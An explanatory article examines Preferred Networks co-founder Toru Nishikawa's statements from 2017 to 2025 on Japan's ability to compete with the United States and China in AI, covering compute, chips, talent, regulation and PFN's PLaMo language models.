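# Toru Nishikawa on Japan's ability to compete with the United States and China in AI

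## Who is Toru Nishikawa, and how did he see Japan's chances before ChatGPT?

Toru Nishikawa, born in Tokyo in 1982, is a Japanese entrepreneur who co-founded the artificial intelligence (AI) company Preferred Networks (PFN). He was its chief executive until November 2025, when he became chairman. PFN designs its own AI chips and trains its own language models, both fields led by much larger American and Chinese companies, and Nishikawa has commented briefly several times on whether Japan can compete. He made some of these comments before the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, which brought generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content) to a mass public, and some after, so comparing them can help show whether his view changed.

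Nishikawa came to AI through programming and hardware. In METI Journal's *‘Unicorn’ president believes passion, obsession drive innovation* (2020), a conversation with the computer scientist Ikuo Takeuchi, he recalled picking up his father's introduction to the BASIC programming language around the fourth grade. His parents would not buy him a computer, so he worked on code on paper. Later, he wanted to know how computers worked, which led him to Kei Hiraki's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. Preferred Networks' *経営者略歴* (2025), a biographical sheet on the founders, lists a master's degree in 2007 and a project on a hardware description language, which engineers use to specify circuits. MITOU, a government programme for young software talent, supported the project.

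In 2006, while still a graduate student, Nishikawa started Preferred Infrastructure with Daisuke Okanohara, a classmate since their first year, and a few others. The company wrote search and language-processing software. The founders were all engineers with, in Nishikawa's words, "zero knowledge about making money". He and Okanohara founded PFN in March 2014 to put deep learning to practical use. Their *Co-Founders' Message* now describes a company that works on everything from semiconductors to applications.

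Okanohara replaced Nishikawa as chief executive of Preferred Networks (PFN) on 26 November 2025, and Nishikawa became chairman. According to the company's *Notice Regarding Title Changes* (2025), Okanohara took charge of technology development and its use in society. Nishikawa is responsible for relations with outside stakeholders, the company's culture and values, staff development, and medium- and long-term growth. In his own comment, he added governance and long-term strategy. PFN's technical and commercial statements since that date are therefore more likely to reflect Okanohara's decisions than Nishikawa's.

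### Deep learning for cars and factories

Deep learning builds software from examples. The software is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters from data, and inference runs the finished model on new inputs. Training and inference have different requirements. Engineers train a self-driving system in a data centre on huge quantities of recorded driving, but inference happens in the car, on whatever electricity the car can spare. Compute is the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that the American company Nvidia dominates.

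A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are foundation models trained mainly on text. PFN's early models were narrower. One recognised cars and pedestrians, and another learned where a robot should grip an object. PFN's LLM series, PLaMo, came later.

PFN first applied its AI to machines. In a comment for *株式会社Preferred Networks* (2016), an award citation from the industry association JEITA, the company said it was pushing hardest in manufacturing and in transport, including self-driving. Shohei Hido, then its chief research officer, showed the commercial reasoning with a chart in *How AI Revolutionizes Robotics and Automotive Industries* (2016) that placed PFN in industrial uses of AI, away from the consumer services of Google and Facebook. At the time, PFN had 30 engineers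 and researchers, and its investors were Toyota, the telecoms company NTT and the robot maker Fanuc.

Those partners brought data as well as money. Google could train on what people searched for and Facebook on what they posted. PFN had neither, but Fanuc's robots and Toyota's cars gave it data that the American companies had not yet claimed. *Japanese start-up taking robots to the next level*, a 2018 profile in The National, describes how Fanuc's chairman, Yoshiharu Inaba, met the founders in early 2015 and agreed after an hour to invest $9 million and open up the data from thousands of factory robots. Toyota invested $10 million four months later and another $100 million in August 2017. Alpeyev (2018) reported in *This $2bn AI startup aims to teach factory robots to think* that investors by then valued PFN at more than $2 billion, which made it Japan's most valuable startup. Its only product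 on public sale or display was an application that coloured in manga drawings.

The demonstrations from these years produced real but modest results. At a Las Vegas trade show in 2016, six model Priuses learned by trial and error to drive around an obstacle course without colliding. Sharing their experience let them learn this in about two hours. A Fanuc robot taught itself overnight to pick parts out of a jumbled bin, a task that might take a human several days to program, and eight robots learning together needed an hour. Nishikawa's slides for a government committee, *製造業とディープラーニング* ("Manufacturing and Deep Learning"), describe a deep learning system that warned of a robot's breakdown about 40 days ahead, while the existing method warned only just before it.

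### The comparisons he drew

Nishikawa made his most detailed comparison of Japan with foreign competitors on 27 April 2017, when he spoke to a committee on industrial strategy at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). According to METI's minutes, *産業構造審議会 新産業構造部会 第１６回 議事録*, he said that innovation in AI depends on training with data on an unprecedented scale and on having overwhelming compute. He expected the necessary data to become available as more machines went online, but not the necessary compute, so he urged Japan to speed up research on supercomputing and to develop processors specifically for deep learning.

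A committee member asked what form this national computing capacity should take. Nishikawa replied that the big North American IT companies bought tens of thousands of GPUs a year from Nvidia but employed thousands of researchers, so each researcher had about ten or fewer. PFN was buying about 1,000, or 20 to 30 per researcher, and a single experiment could use all 1,000. He put their combined power at about 10 petaflops (ten thousand trillion calculations a second), roughly that of the K computer, then Japan's best-known supercomputer.

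By GPUs per head, a small Japanese company was ahead. But that measure is generous to a small company, because it reflects how freely each researcher can experiment. The largest model a company can train depends on how many GPUs it can put on one job, and a buyer of tens of thousands can use far more than a buyer of 1,000. Nishikawa more or less granted this in the same answer. He said that methods were becoming public and driving data was unlimited, so the bottleneck was the infrastructure to process the data. He cited a public set of eight million YouTube videos, and guessed that only companies with giant infrastructure, such as Facebook and Google, would be able to publish research using it.

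He also said deep learning would come to need 1 to 10 exaflops of computing power, 100 to 1,000 times the capacity PFN was assembling. A 10-petaflop machine cost between one and two billion yen. At that price, the low end of his range would have cost more than 100 billion yen, at least ten times what Toyota invested in PFN that summer.

Nishikawa proposed replacing GPUs with chips designed for deep learning. In his slides for the April meeting, *IoTのエンジンとなるディープラーニング* ("Deep Learning, the Engine of the Internet of Things"), he wrote that GPUs waste power on functions that deep learning does not use. He estimated that electricity for a competitive computing installation built from GPUs would cost tens to hundreds of billions of yen a year. Low-power chips require very precise design, which Japan had long been good at, so he saw dedicated processors as a big opportunity for the country. PFN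 had already started developing one with Junichiro Makino, known for the GRAPE series of special-purpose computers. PFN's processor series is now called MN-Core. Nishikawa asked for state support, because chip development costs more than a startup can easily afford, and for measures to help engineers leave large semiconductor companies that were not using their skills.

Nishikawa was most hopeful about inference in vehicles. Nvidia's computer for experimental self-driving cars drew about 200 watts, which he thought only an electric car could properly supply, and he wanted that figure cut to a tenth or less. Chips in cars also have to cope with electrical noise. Japanese companies were strong in automotive semiconductors, and he told METI's committee that Japan still had a good chance of winning in that field.

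He warned, however, that Japan's existing skill in chip design could lose its value if deep learning changed the whole design process. Designers had traditionally relied on experience to guess where the wiring on a circuit would become congested, but he said companies such as Taiwan's TSMC were moving towards predicting this with deep learning. His optimism in 2017 was therefore limited to particular kinds of chip, and it depended on Japanese designers adopting the new methods before others made the old ones obsolete.

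Nishikawa's foreign reference points were North American IT companies and TSMC, and he did not mention China. Another participant at the same meeting, Ataka, predicted that China would probably overtake the United States and that the two countries would divide the new data industries between them if Japan held back.

### The August 2017 talk

Four months later Nishikawa joined a panel that METI and its research institute RIETI hosted on the government's industrial strategy. The programme, *New Industrial Structure Vision* (RIETI, 2017), lists him beside the economist Motoshige Itoh, who chaired the committee Nishikawa had addressed in April. The public record of his contribution is a slide deck, again titled *IoTのエンジンとなるディープラーニング* (Nishikawa, 2017). Much of it repeats the April slides.

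The deck opens with the manga colouring tool and a robot as examples of deep learning in industry. The robot came second in Amazon's 2016 contest for picking goods off warehouse shelves, tied on points with the winner. The deck then turns to Chainer, PFN's free software framework for building neural networks, released in June 2015. A chart compares how well Chainer and three rivals, including Google's TensorFlow and Microsoft's CNTK, scaled across many GPUs. The deck makes no other comparison with American companies and none with Chinese ones. In April Nishikawa had said that Chainer was well ahead at 128 GPUs, while conceding that it ran somewhat slower than the others on one machine. But PFN stopped developing Chainer in December 2019 and moved its research to PyTorch, a framework from Facebook.

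The "new computing" in the talk is what PFN named edge-heavy computing. Sending everything that robots and cars record to a distant data centre clogs the network, so PFN proposed processing much of it close to the machines. The aim was to let a model learn from as much data as possible, since data is of little use if nobody can process it.

Nishikawa wrote on one slide that to lead an industry with AI, a company must combine data and compute to build the best trained model, because trained models are easy to copy and coming second brings no competitive strength. The reasoning has a gap, since a follower might do well by copying the leader's model. He presumably meant that the leader can copy its own model to every customer at almost no cost while keeping it from rivals, in which case the argument holds. Any country with less compute than the leaders would then be at a disadvantage, though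 he did not draw that conclusion about Japan.

Nishikawa did mention Japan's competitiveness in August, when discussing regulation. PFN had walked out of a communications ministry council in January 2017 over proposed guidelines for AI development, which it thought would discourage the use of deep learning. Nishikawa objected that the debate lumped deep learning, which was already spreading through industry, together with artificial general intelligence, which nobody yet knew how to build. He wrote that restricting deep learning out of fear of artificial general intelligence would only make Japan lose its competitiveness.

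### Speed, and the ambition to match Google

In his slides on manufacturing, Nishikawa had also warned the METI committee that anyone who waits for standards or consensus will lose, and that somebody has to take the lead. In undated slides for the communications ministry, *IoT活用を加速するディープラーニング* ("Deep Learning to Accelerate Use of the Internet of Things"), he applied the point to industrial consortia, in which he expected slow companies to hold back fast ones. He added on the same slide that the amount of compute can sometimes decide who wins. He presented these as general rules and did not compare Japanese companies with American ones, although his ministry audience would very likely have seen how the rules applied to them.

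In a February 2018 handout for the communications minister, *総務大臣懇談会 参考資料*, he raised a different kind of obstacle. He argued that Japan's minimum wage was too low because automation will not spread where human labour is cheaper. He also asked the state to prepare standard datasets for evaluating machine learning in areas such as self-driving. The handout does not compare Japan with other countries.

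Press coverage of Nishikawa in these years often mentions Google, usually in the journalist's words rather than his. Rothenberg (2016), in *Preferred Networks’ technology plans to drive your car and ship your Amazon goods*, wrote that Nishikawa wanted to stay a step ahead of Google, and quoted him as thinking that at full pace PFN could "become number one in the world". Nikkei Asian Review's *Japanese unicorn promises 'robots for everyone' in 5 years*, from when he was 35, describes his aim to make PFN a global leader like Google or Apple by selling affordable household robots. Publicity for a January 2019 television interview, listed on TheTVDB as *A Deep Learning Start-up Challenges the World* (2019), described him as convinced that PFN had a chance of challenging Google in automated driving, pharmaceuticals and personal robotics.

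These are a founder's hopes for his company and weak evidence of what he thought about Japan. In the 2018 profile, Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo computer scientist, not Nishikawa, expressed the view that industrial machinery was an area where a Japanese company "stands a chance of winning". Nishikawa said in the same article that people kept bringing him plans for a beautiful new office, but he would rather spend the money on computing clusters.

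In his conversation with Takeuchi, which METI's online journal ran in two parts in April 2020, Nishikawa discussed hiring and starting a company but did not compare Japan with the United States or China. PFN had about 300 employees by then, at least 13 of them MITOU graduates. In the first part, METI Journal's *AI startup co-founder, expert discuss 20 years of MITOU Program* (2020), he said he looked first for knowledge of computer science. His colleagues disagreed about whether to give applicants a coding exam. He favoured one, to see whether candidates who understood the theory could also apply it. For former interns, PFN considered how they had found and tackled problems over two months. In the second part, he said MITOU had made his first company possible by supporting him and introducing him to lawyers and accountants.

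## Why does Nishikawa think Japan fell behind the United States and China?

Nishikawa gave his most direct explanation of Japan's lag in a single paragraph of *Why Is Japan the Only Country Unable to Grow?* (2025), which the Nippon Institute for Research Advancement (NIRA), a Tokyo think tank, published in June. NIRA interviewed him and four others between February and April of that year. It asked why new businesses struggle to emerge in Japan and what would make the country more competitive, so his answer concerns the whole economy and not only AI.

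Nishikawa argued that Japan underestimated how fast computers would improve and failed to keep up. Over several decades, better processors and the internet made it possible to deliver a service instantly to one or two billion people. Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia grew by taking advantage of these improvements. Japan's digital transformation, the rebuilding of ordinary business around software and data, came late. In the Japanese original, he called it a lap behind and only starting to spread. He added that the United States and China have overwhelmingly more computer science students, and that Japan's delay in training people now shows as a difference in national strength.

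Nishikawa considered the misjudgement the root cause, but he did not explain how it led to the other problems. A country that expects little of computers will train few computer scientists, but having few of them, especially in senior posts, could just as plausibly be why it expects too little. Either could delay digital transformation, which would also reduce demand for programmers.

### The speed of computing

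Computers did improve fast, but most of the growth in AI computing power since 2022 came from buying more chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University, estimates that leading AI chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, capacity in the survey's data rose about 60-fold, while the power capacity of AI data centres rose about 34-fold, so more computation per watt accounts for less than a doubling. Both numbers are inflated because the data included more chipmakers from 2024. Purchases have continued to grow, but more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5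 times a year since 2024.

Japan could have forecast the progress of chips perfectly and still fallen behind if nobody was willing to pay for enough of them. Some people in Japan, including Nishikawa, did foresee the growth in computing. METI's committee heard his forecast of soaring demand for compute eight years before he blamed the country for underestimating computers, but it may not have believed a startup founder.

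Other contributors to the NIRA issue put more weight on unwillingness to take risks. In *The Sandbox System Enables Rapid Development of New Technologies and Business Models*, Nakahara, a Cabinet Secretariat official, writes that Japan has enough ideas but struggles to put them to use. He thinks past success has made companies and government bodies reluctant to take risks. He cites the distribution of return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns), which is weak evidence, since returns can be low for many reasons besides caution. Hiroki Koga, whose company grows strawberries indoors in New York, argued that Japan is too comfortable, with enough demand at home that few people take risks abroad. If they are right, Japanese companies may have understood the trend but chosen not to bet on it.

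Nishikawa also left out the decline of Japan's chip industry. Japanese companies sold about half of the world's chips in the late 1980s and now sell less than a tenth. A strong yen and American trade measures, including tariffs in 1987, contributed to this decline, and neither had much to do with misjudging computers.

### Platforms, compute and investment

The evidence better supports his point about the American platform companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta (Facebook's parent), Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Oracle are on Nishikawa's list. A search engine or online shop with a billion users brings in the profits to buy chips and gives its owner a use for them. Japan has no consumer internet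 company of that size.

The newest estimate by country, which Epoch AI derived from customs records in October 2026, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts by owner, gives Chinese companies a smaller share, just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's compute.

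Epoch AI found that as of May 2025 Japan played only a marginal role in large GPU clusters, as did Germany and France, although all three had been leaders in traditional supercomputing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because companies can rent capacity remotely. A Japanese developer could train a model in an American data centre. Few seem to have done so on a large scale, however. Poleg divides the estimated training compute of notable models by country and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it.

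This history makes it hard to believe that Japan, which had built the K computer, simply undervalued computers. Epoch AI attributes the shift mainly to the growing dominance of large technology companies, most of them American. If that is right, Japan knew how to build big computers but lacked companies with a commercial reason to keep buying them.

The gap in private investment is also very large. American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web (2026), and California alone accounted for $218 billion. Quartz points out that the Chinese figure greatly understates the country's total spending, because it excludes government guidance funds, which channel public money into AI. Investors put money where they expect returns, so one year's investment results from an existing lead as much as it creates a future one. The same is true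 of compute. Both help explain why Japan would struggle to catch up now, but they are poor evidence of why it fell behind.

### Computer scientists

Nishikawa gave no numbers for computer science students. The nearest measure in the Stanford survey is a count of "AI authors and inventors", people outside China whose work is visible in research, data repositories or new models. The survey also allows some other comparisons:

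| Measure | United States | China | Japan | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | not covered | about 6,300 | People with visible AI work, not students |
| AI patents granted per 100,000 people, 2024 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 4.3 | Patents, under differing national rules |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 222 | Sites, whatever their size |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | not on the chart | Models that Epoch AI judged important |

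The United States has about 65 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, and Japan has about five. The count probably misses many company engineers who publish nothing, but the gap is wide enough to support Nishikawa's comparison with the United States.

The evidence that China has far more trained people than Japan is indirect and includes no count of students. Stanford HAI reports that China accounted for 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and that the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. According to Kazuto Ataka's slides for a government council on education in December 2021, China began teaching deep learning in secondary schools in 2018.

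A country can have many AI researchers without producing leading models. India and Germany each have around 50,000 of the people in Stanford's count, about eight times as many as Japan, yet neither appears on the chart of notable models for 2025. South Korea has slightly fewer than Japan but released five notable models, and one company, LG, contributed to four of them. Similarly, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 95 notable models worldwide.

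Epoch AI selects models for the list by hand, based on state-of-the-art results, historical significance or heavy citation, so a model built mainly for Japanese users could easily be left off. The chart also covers only selected countries, but those countries account for so many of the 95 models that Japan can have had very few. Still, South Korea's result suggests that one determined company can put a country on the list before it has closed its talent gap.

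Japan received almost as many AI patents per person in 2024 as the United States did, which does not fit a simple shortage of talent either. The comparison is rough because patent rules differ between countries, but it fits Nakahara's view that Japan's difficulty lies in building businesses on its inventions.

In an earlier paper for NIRA, *「AI人材」育成の真価は課題設定能力* ("The Real Value of Training 'AI Talent' Is the Ability to Define Problems"), the Stanford scholar Kenji Kushida (2020) questioned whether Japan should concentrate on training people to build AI. He argued that Japan most needed managers and employees who could use AI tools well. Such skills would do more for Japan's late digital transformation than for its shortage of foundation models. Nishikawa, by contrast, wants better training for engineers, partly because he thinks generative AI gives Japan a chance to catch up.

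### Regulation and seniority

Richard Dasher, who directs Stanford's US-Asia Technology Management Center, told NIRA that the main obstacle to new business in Japan is the country's attitude to regulation. American companies develop and launch a product, and after a trial period the government considers what rules the product needs. In Japan the government considers rules first, and companies tend to wait for it to decide before they develop anything. Yasufumi Kanemaru, NIRA's chairperson and the head of Future Corporation, blames rules that ministries wrote in the twentieth century and have been fatally slow to revise. He gives ride-sharing as an example.

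Nishikawa thinks companies misread the technology, but Dasher's competing explanation allows that they may understand it and still wait for the government. Nishikawa did not mention AI regulation in the 2025 interview, although he had objected to proposed AI guidelines in 2017.

The better explanation probably depends on the product. Rules can hold back products like electric scooters, which Japan regulated as mopeds until trials under a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme Nakahara helped to create, led to changes in the law. Such delays can badly hurt a business that needs access to public roads, which PFN's work on self-driving required. They explain much less about language models, because a company needs no comparable permission to train one. Japan passed a national AI law in 2025, as Stanford HAI notes, but the gap was already wide by then.

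Nishikawa reported a shortage of computer science students but did not explain it. Kanemaru said he had urged academics for more than a decade to train more of them, and that no university had made major changes to its range of departments. He blames seniority, arguing that professors with no value in the global market stay at the top and hold back talented younger people. In support he cites Dasher, who said that Japanese universities treat assistant professors as subordinates of full professors and should give young people more opportunity and responsibility. Kanemaru, not Dasher, connected this to the number of computer science places.

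The connection is plausible, since a new department usually takes money or posts from an old one, and senior professors have the most to lose. But Kanemaru overstated the lack of change. NIRA's November 2017 issue, to which he also contributed, features the dean of a data science faculty at Shiga University. That faculty is a clear exception, though far from a national expansion.

Kanemaru also wrote that the experts in the 2025 issue blame Japan's weak growth on outdated laws, reliance on precedent and seniority. This describes Nishikawa's interview poorly, because the only rules he criticised were those for public procurement.

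### Government contracts

Nishikawa said that government support for startups is working and should continue, but that the requirements for public contracts still keep startups out of large projects. He did not specify the requirements or claim that they caused Japan's lag. He raised them at the end of the interview as a request for further reform, which could benefit PFN.

Others in the issue supported parts of Nishikawa's explanation. Dasher called Japan generous to startups by international standards, but wanted the government to stop putting large companies' wishes first. Kanemaru observed that large corporations descended from the old conglomerates dominate Japan's defence industry and leave no room for newcomers.

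Government contracts probably don't explain much of the American lead in AI. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. That is about 7% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone. Government contracts could matter more to an individual startup, because a large project brings steady income and can reassure other customers.

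Estonia has tried a different remedy. Rene Ehasalu of the country's defence industry association told NIRA that a 2024 policy requires major defence purchases to involve domestic companies. A similar rule in Japan might not help the startups Nishikawa had in mind, because it could send more work to established contractors.

### How China fits his explanation

In explaining why Japan fell behind, Nishikawa mentioned China only when comparing student numbers, and he named no Chinese company. The omission is more noticeable than in 2017 because China's DeepSeek had just attracted worldwide attention with a model that rivalled American ones. Dasher discussed DeepSeek and added that China has a problem with the quality of its data.

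Nishikawa could have used China to strengthen his case. Alibaba and ByteDance, which built huge online businesses before generative AI, have developed some of China's notable models, as Google and Meta have in the United States. China also released 30 notable models in 2025 with far less compute than the United States, which suggests that skilled people can partly make up for a shortage of chips. But China still has much more compute than Japan, as well as state funds and smuggled chips, so student numbers alone cannot explain its success.

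## What changed in his assessment after ChatGPT?

ChatGPT changed PFN's business much more visibly than it changed Nishikawa's stated view of Japan. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, PFN had published its own LLM, in a field it had previously judged hard to enter. Nishikawa still spoke mostly about computing power, as he had in 2017. His one clearly new argument came in early 2025, when he suggested that generative AI gives Japan a chance to catch up because it changes what programmers do.

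### The 2023 slides on computing

Nishikawa mentioned ChatGPT in slides for the communications ministry, *AIの新しい応用と、それを支える計算基盤の進化* ("New Applications of AI and the Evolution of the Computing Infrastructure Behind Them"). The slides are undated, but he probably presented them on 22 March 2023. PFN spoke to an expert panel on data centres that day, according to the ministry's minutes, *第５回 デジタルインフラ（DC等）整備に関する有識者会合 議事要旨* (2023). The minutes don't include the speaker's name or the talk's title, but the subject fits, and a panel member mentioned MN-Core, PFN's chip series, which also appears in the slides.

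The slides begin with two examples of AI replacing slower methods. Making a photorealistic computer-generated video used to take several months to a year, but took a day when AI estimated the shape, colour and movement of objects. Simulating 4,880 atoms for materials research would have taken several hundred years on a 36-core processor with the conventional method, which calculates how electrons behave. The AI method took 35 minutes. That is millions of times faster, although the longer time must be an extrapolation and 36 cores is a modest baseline. Nishikawa expected many kinds of computation to be rebuilt around AI in this way.

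He then turned to an OpenAI chart showing the computing needed to train leading AI systems doubling every three to four months. PFN had added ChatGPT to the chart, and Nishikawa expected generative AI to push demand up further. Doubling at that pace means growth of 8 to 16 times a year. The largest training runs could not grow that fast for long, because they are limited by the supply of chips, and the world's total AI computing capacity has grown far more slowly since 2022.

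A panel member gave a lower figure, saying that deep learning had raised the demand for computing about 100,000-fold in roughly ten years. That is a doubling about every seven months. The member expected better chips to fall short and electricity use to rise, but added that some people question whether so much computing is necessary.

Most of Nishikawa's remaining slides deal with electricity. Nvidia's H100 chip could draw up to 700 watts, and he noted that a single server now used at least as much power as a household. Air cooling would no longer be enough, so data centres would need water cooling and a design that treats the building and the servers as one system. He also saw an advantage in AI work, which can adjust to changes in renewable power supply better than ordinary data-centre applications can. A training run, for example, can pause when the wind drops.

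He concluded that large amounts of cheap, low-carbon computing would support many civilian uses and contribute greatly to Japan's industrial development. The slides do not compare Japan with the United States or China. His argument extends the one he made in 2017 for processors that waste less power, and he uses ChatGPT mainly as new evidence for it.

Japan imports most of its fuel, so cheap electricity is not an obvious strength. According to the communications ministry, which ran the panel jointly with METI, the panel's members favoured Hokkaido and Kyushu as data-centre hubs to complement Tokyo and Osaka in their interim report of May 2023, along with smaller sites suited to local conditions such as low-carbon power. One member had warned in March that demand was not moving to the regions, because customers want their main systems near the big cities.

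### PFN's move into language models

Shuji Suzuki leads PLaMo's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. In GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025), he recalled that in 2022, before ChatGPT, PFN considered LLMs a difficult business to enter because they need enormous computing resources. The company decided to pursue them seriously the following year, when it learned that the government would launch GENIAC, a programme to support Japanese developers of generative AI. By his account, public support mattered at least as much as ChatGPT.

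PFN released its first PLaMo model before GENIAC's first cycle began, but trained it on a government supercomputer. Okanohara described the model in slides for a March 2024 workshop. PLaMo-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, came out in September 2023 for research and commercial use. PFN trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of Japanese and English, using 480 Nvidia A100 GPUs on METI's ABCI supercomputer for a little under a month. Okanohara put the training efficiency at 41% of the hardware's theoretical maximum.

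Those numbers are consistent with each other. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, or roughly 1.1 × 10²³ in total for this model. At 41% efficiency, 480 A100s would finish in about three weeks.

PFN also set up a subsidiary, Preferred Elements, to develop and sell a multimodal foundation model, which handles more than text. Okanohara was its president by March 2024. PFN announced that the subsidiary would build a model with 100 billion parameters and test pre-training one with a trillion, with support from NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial research.

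The 100-billion-parameter model, PLaMo-100B, was developed in GENIAC's first cycle. Suzuki said the team had only one chance to train it during the development period, "so failure was not an option". The lead in GPUs per researcher that Nishikawa had described in 2017 helped little with LLMs, because one training run can use up the whole budget.

In the second cycle PFN aimed for a smaller model. The first cycle had convinced its engineers that the quality and quantity of data strongly affect performance. They therefore used their own models, including PLaMo-100B, to help create about 100 billion tokens of high-quality Japanese and English text, roughly 50 times the size of Japanese Wikipedia. They wanted the new model to outperform the large one in Japanese at less than a tenth of the computing cost and power. PFN originally planned to combine a 30-billion-parameter model with a "mixture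 of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each token. During training, however, a plain model with 8 billion parameters passed the targets, and PFN and NEDO agreed to drop the more complicated design.

This was good engineering on a tight budget, but a developer with more computing power could have applied the same lessons about data to a much larger model.

### How PLaMo compares with foreign models

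PLaMo 3.1 Prime, the latest general version of PLaMo, came out on 27 October 2026. It can search the web, and its research function plans an investigation and writes a report with sources. Customers can run this function on their own premises and restrict it to confidential documents. But Akinai (2026) reports in *PFN、国産生成AI「PLaMo 3.1 Prime」公開 Deep Research搭載、閉域でも調査* that PFN itself acknowledges the model trails every rival PFN tested in mathematics, coding and answering questions through web search. These abilities are central to the kind of AI that Nishikawa expects programmers to direct.

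Preferred Networks (PFN) does much better in translation. *plamo-3-translate*, a technical post the company published in October 2026, reports that the previous version translated too freely, occasionally added or dropped information, and was weak outside Japanese and English. PFN responded by using several hundred times as much training text and computing for synthetic data. Yang (2026), in *PFN 发布 PLaMo 3 Translate 31B 模型*, reports PFN's claim that the 31-billion-parameter version beats OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the average of four translation benchmarks. The model covers 53 languages, and PFN charges 14 yen per 100,000 characters of input.

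In November PFN released the translation models' weights, the trained parameters that let others run a model. The smallest model has 0.8 billion parameters and can run on a phone without an internet connection. *翻訳特化モデル「PLaMo 3 Translate」をオープンウェイトで公開しました* (2026), from PFN's translation service, reports that even this version outscored specialised translation models from Google and China's Tencent. PFN ran the comparison, partly on its own benchmarks, so the size of the lead deserves some caution.

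Finance gives a more mixed picture. PFN released PLaMo 3.0 Fin, an 8-billion-parameter model for financial institutions, on 9 November 2026. FinWave Japan's *Preferred Networks、金融特化の小規模言語モデルPLaMo 3.0 Finを公開* (2026) gives these results on two Japanese finance benchmarks:

| Model | Developer | Financial knowledge (japanese-lm-fin-harness) | pfmt-bench-fin-ja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral, France | 62.8 | 8.11 |
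| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba, China | 60.1 | 8.53 |
| PLaMo 3.0 Fin 8B | PFN, Japan | 55.8 | 8.35 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google, US | 45.6 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI, US | 43.0 | 7.83 |

Additional financial training raised PLaMo's knowledge score from 48.0 to 55.8, but Alibaba's general-purpose model of about the same size still scored higher. PLaMo beat it by 14 points on questions from the examination for Japanese securities representatives, which covers local rules and practice. These are all small models, and none is the best that OpenAI, Google or Alibaba can build. The results suggest that PFN can compete where Japanese language or institutions matter most but remains behind in general ability.

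### Okanohara's reasons for building models

Okanohara made most of PFN's case for PLaMo. He led the work on the model as chief technology officer before he became chief executive. Nishikawa, who was chief executive at the time, presumably approved the investment, but PLaMo's existence is weak evidence of what he thought about Japan's ability to compete.

In the March 2024 slides, Okanohara described AI as social infrastructure that will support much of work and daily life, including factories, transport, health care and education. He expected it to relieve labour shortages and to give everyone good schooling and medical care. PFN would supply both the large foundation models and the computing behind them. In an April 2026 talk at the finance ministry's research institute, he discussed domestic AI alongside "physical AI", which controls machines in the real world.

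Treating AI as infrastructure is a good reason to want reliable models, but it is a reason to build them in Japan only if foreign suppliers might withdraw them, raise prices or neglect Japanese needs. Confidentiality is a weaker reason than it seems, because a Japanese bank can run Qwen or Gemma, whose weights are also public, on its own servers, just as it can run PLaMo. The securities examination is better evidence for a domestic developer, because few foreign companies would bother to optimise for it. But a Japanese company could train a foreign open-weight model on the same material, probably for less than it costs to build one from scratch.

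### The chance to catch up

In the NIRA interview, Nishikawa said that AI had until then only assisted programmers, but that in future programmers would give it instructions and check the code it wrote. He thought Japan would become more competitive if it seized on this change and properly educated engineers for it.

He was right about where programming was heading. AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies, and people direct and review it. But American and Chinese programmers have the same tools or better ones, so this change does not by itself help Japan catch up.

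Whether a country short of programmers gains more from AI depends on whether AI multiplies each programmer's output or adds the same amount to every country's. Suppose one country has 10 programmers and another has 100. If AI doubles what each programmer can do, the second country still produces ten times as much software. If AI instead gives each country the equivalent of 100 extra programmers, the totals become 110 and 200, and the gap shrinks to less than two to one. Nishikawa's argument depends on something like the second case. He offered no evidence for it. Comparing how much software output has risen in countries with many programmers and countries with few would test it directly.

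The second case is less likely for two reasons. First, AI agents run on compute, so the number of AI programmers a country can run depends on how many chips it owns or can afford to rent. The United States has far more chips and money than Japan, whose bottleneck would shift from people to computing power, which Nishikawa had worried about since 2017. Second, people who could not have written a program themselves will often miss what is wrong with it, so experienced engineers may become more valuable, and Japan has too few of them.

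Nishikawa's emphasis on education partly addresses the second problem. A country that retrains its engineers early could have an advantage for a while, even if every country has the same tools. But he says Japan responded late to earlier advances in computing, and he gave no reason to expect it to act first this time.

Later in the same interview he made a stronger argument, that Japan should compete in fields where it already excels and use AI and software to make those businesses more valuable. He named machinery, chemistry and entertainment. His example was PFN's atomic simulator. AI speeds up the discovery of new materials, the materials improve semiconductors, and better semiconductors run better AI. American companies can buy the same coding tools as a Japanese chemical company, but they cannot as easily buy its production experience or data. The argument works less well against China,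 which also has an enormous manufacturing industry.

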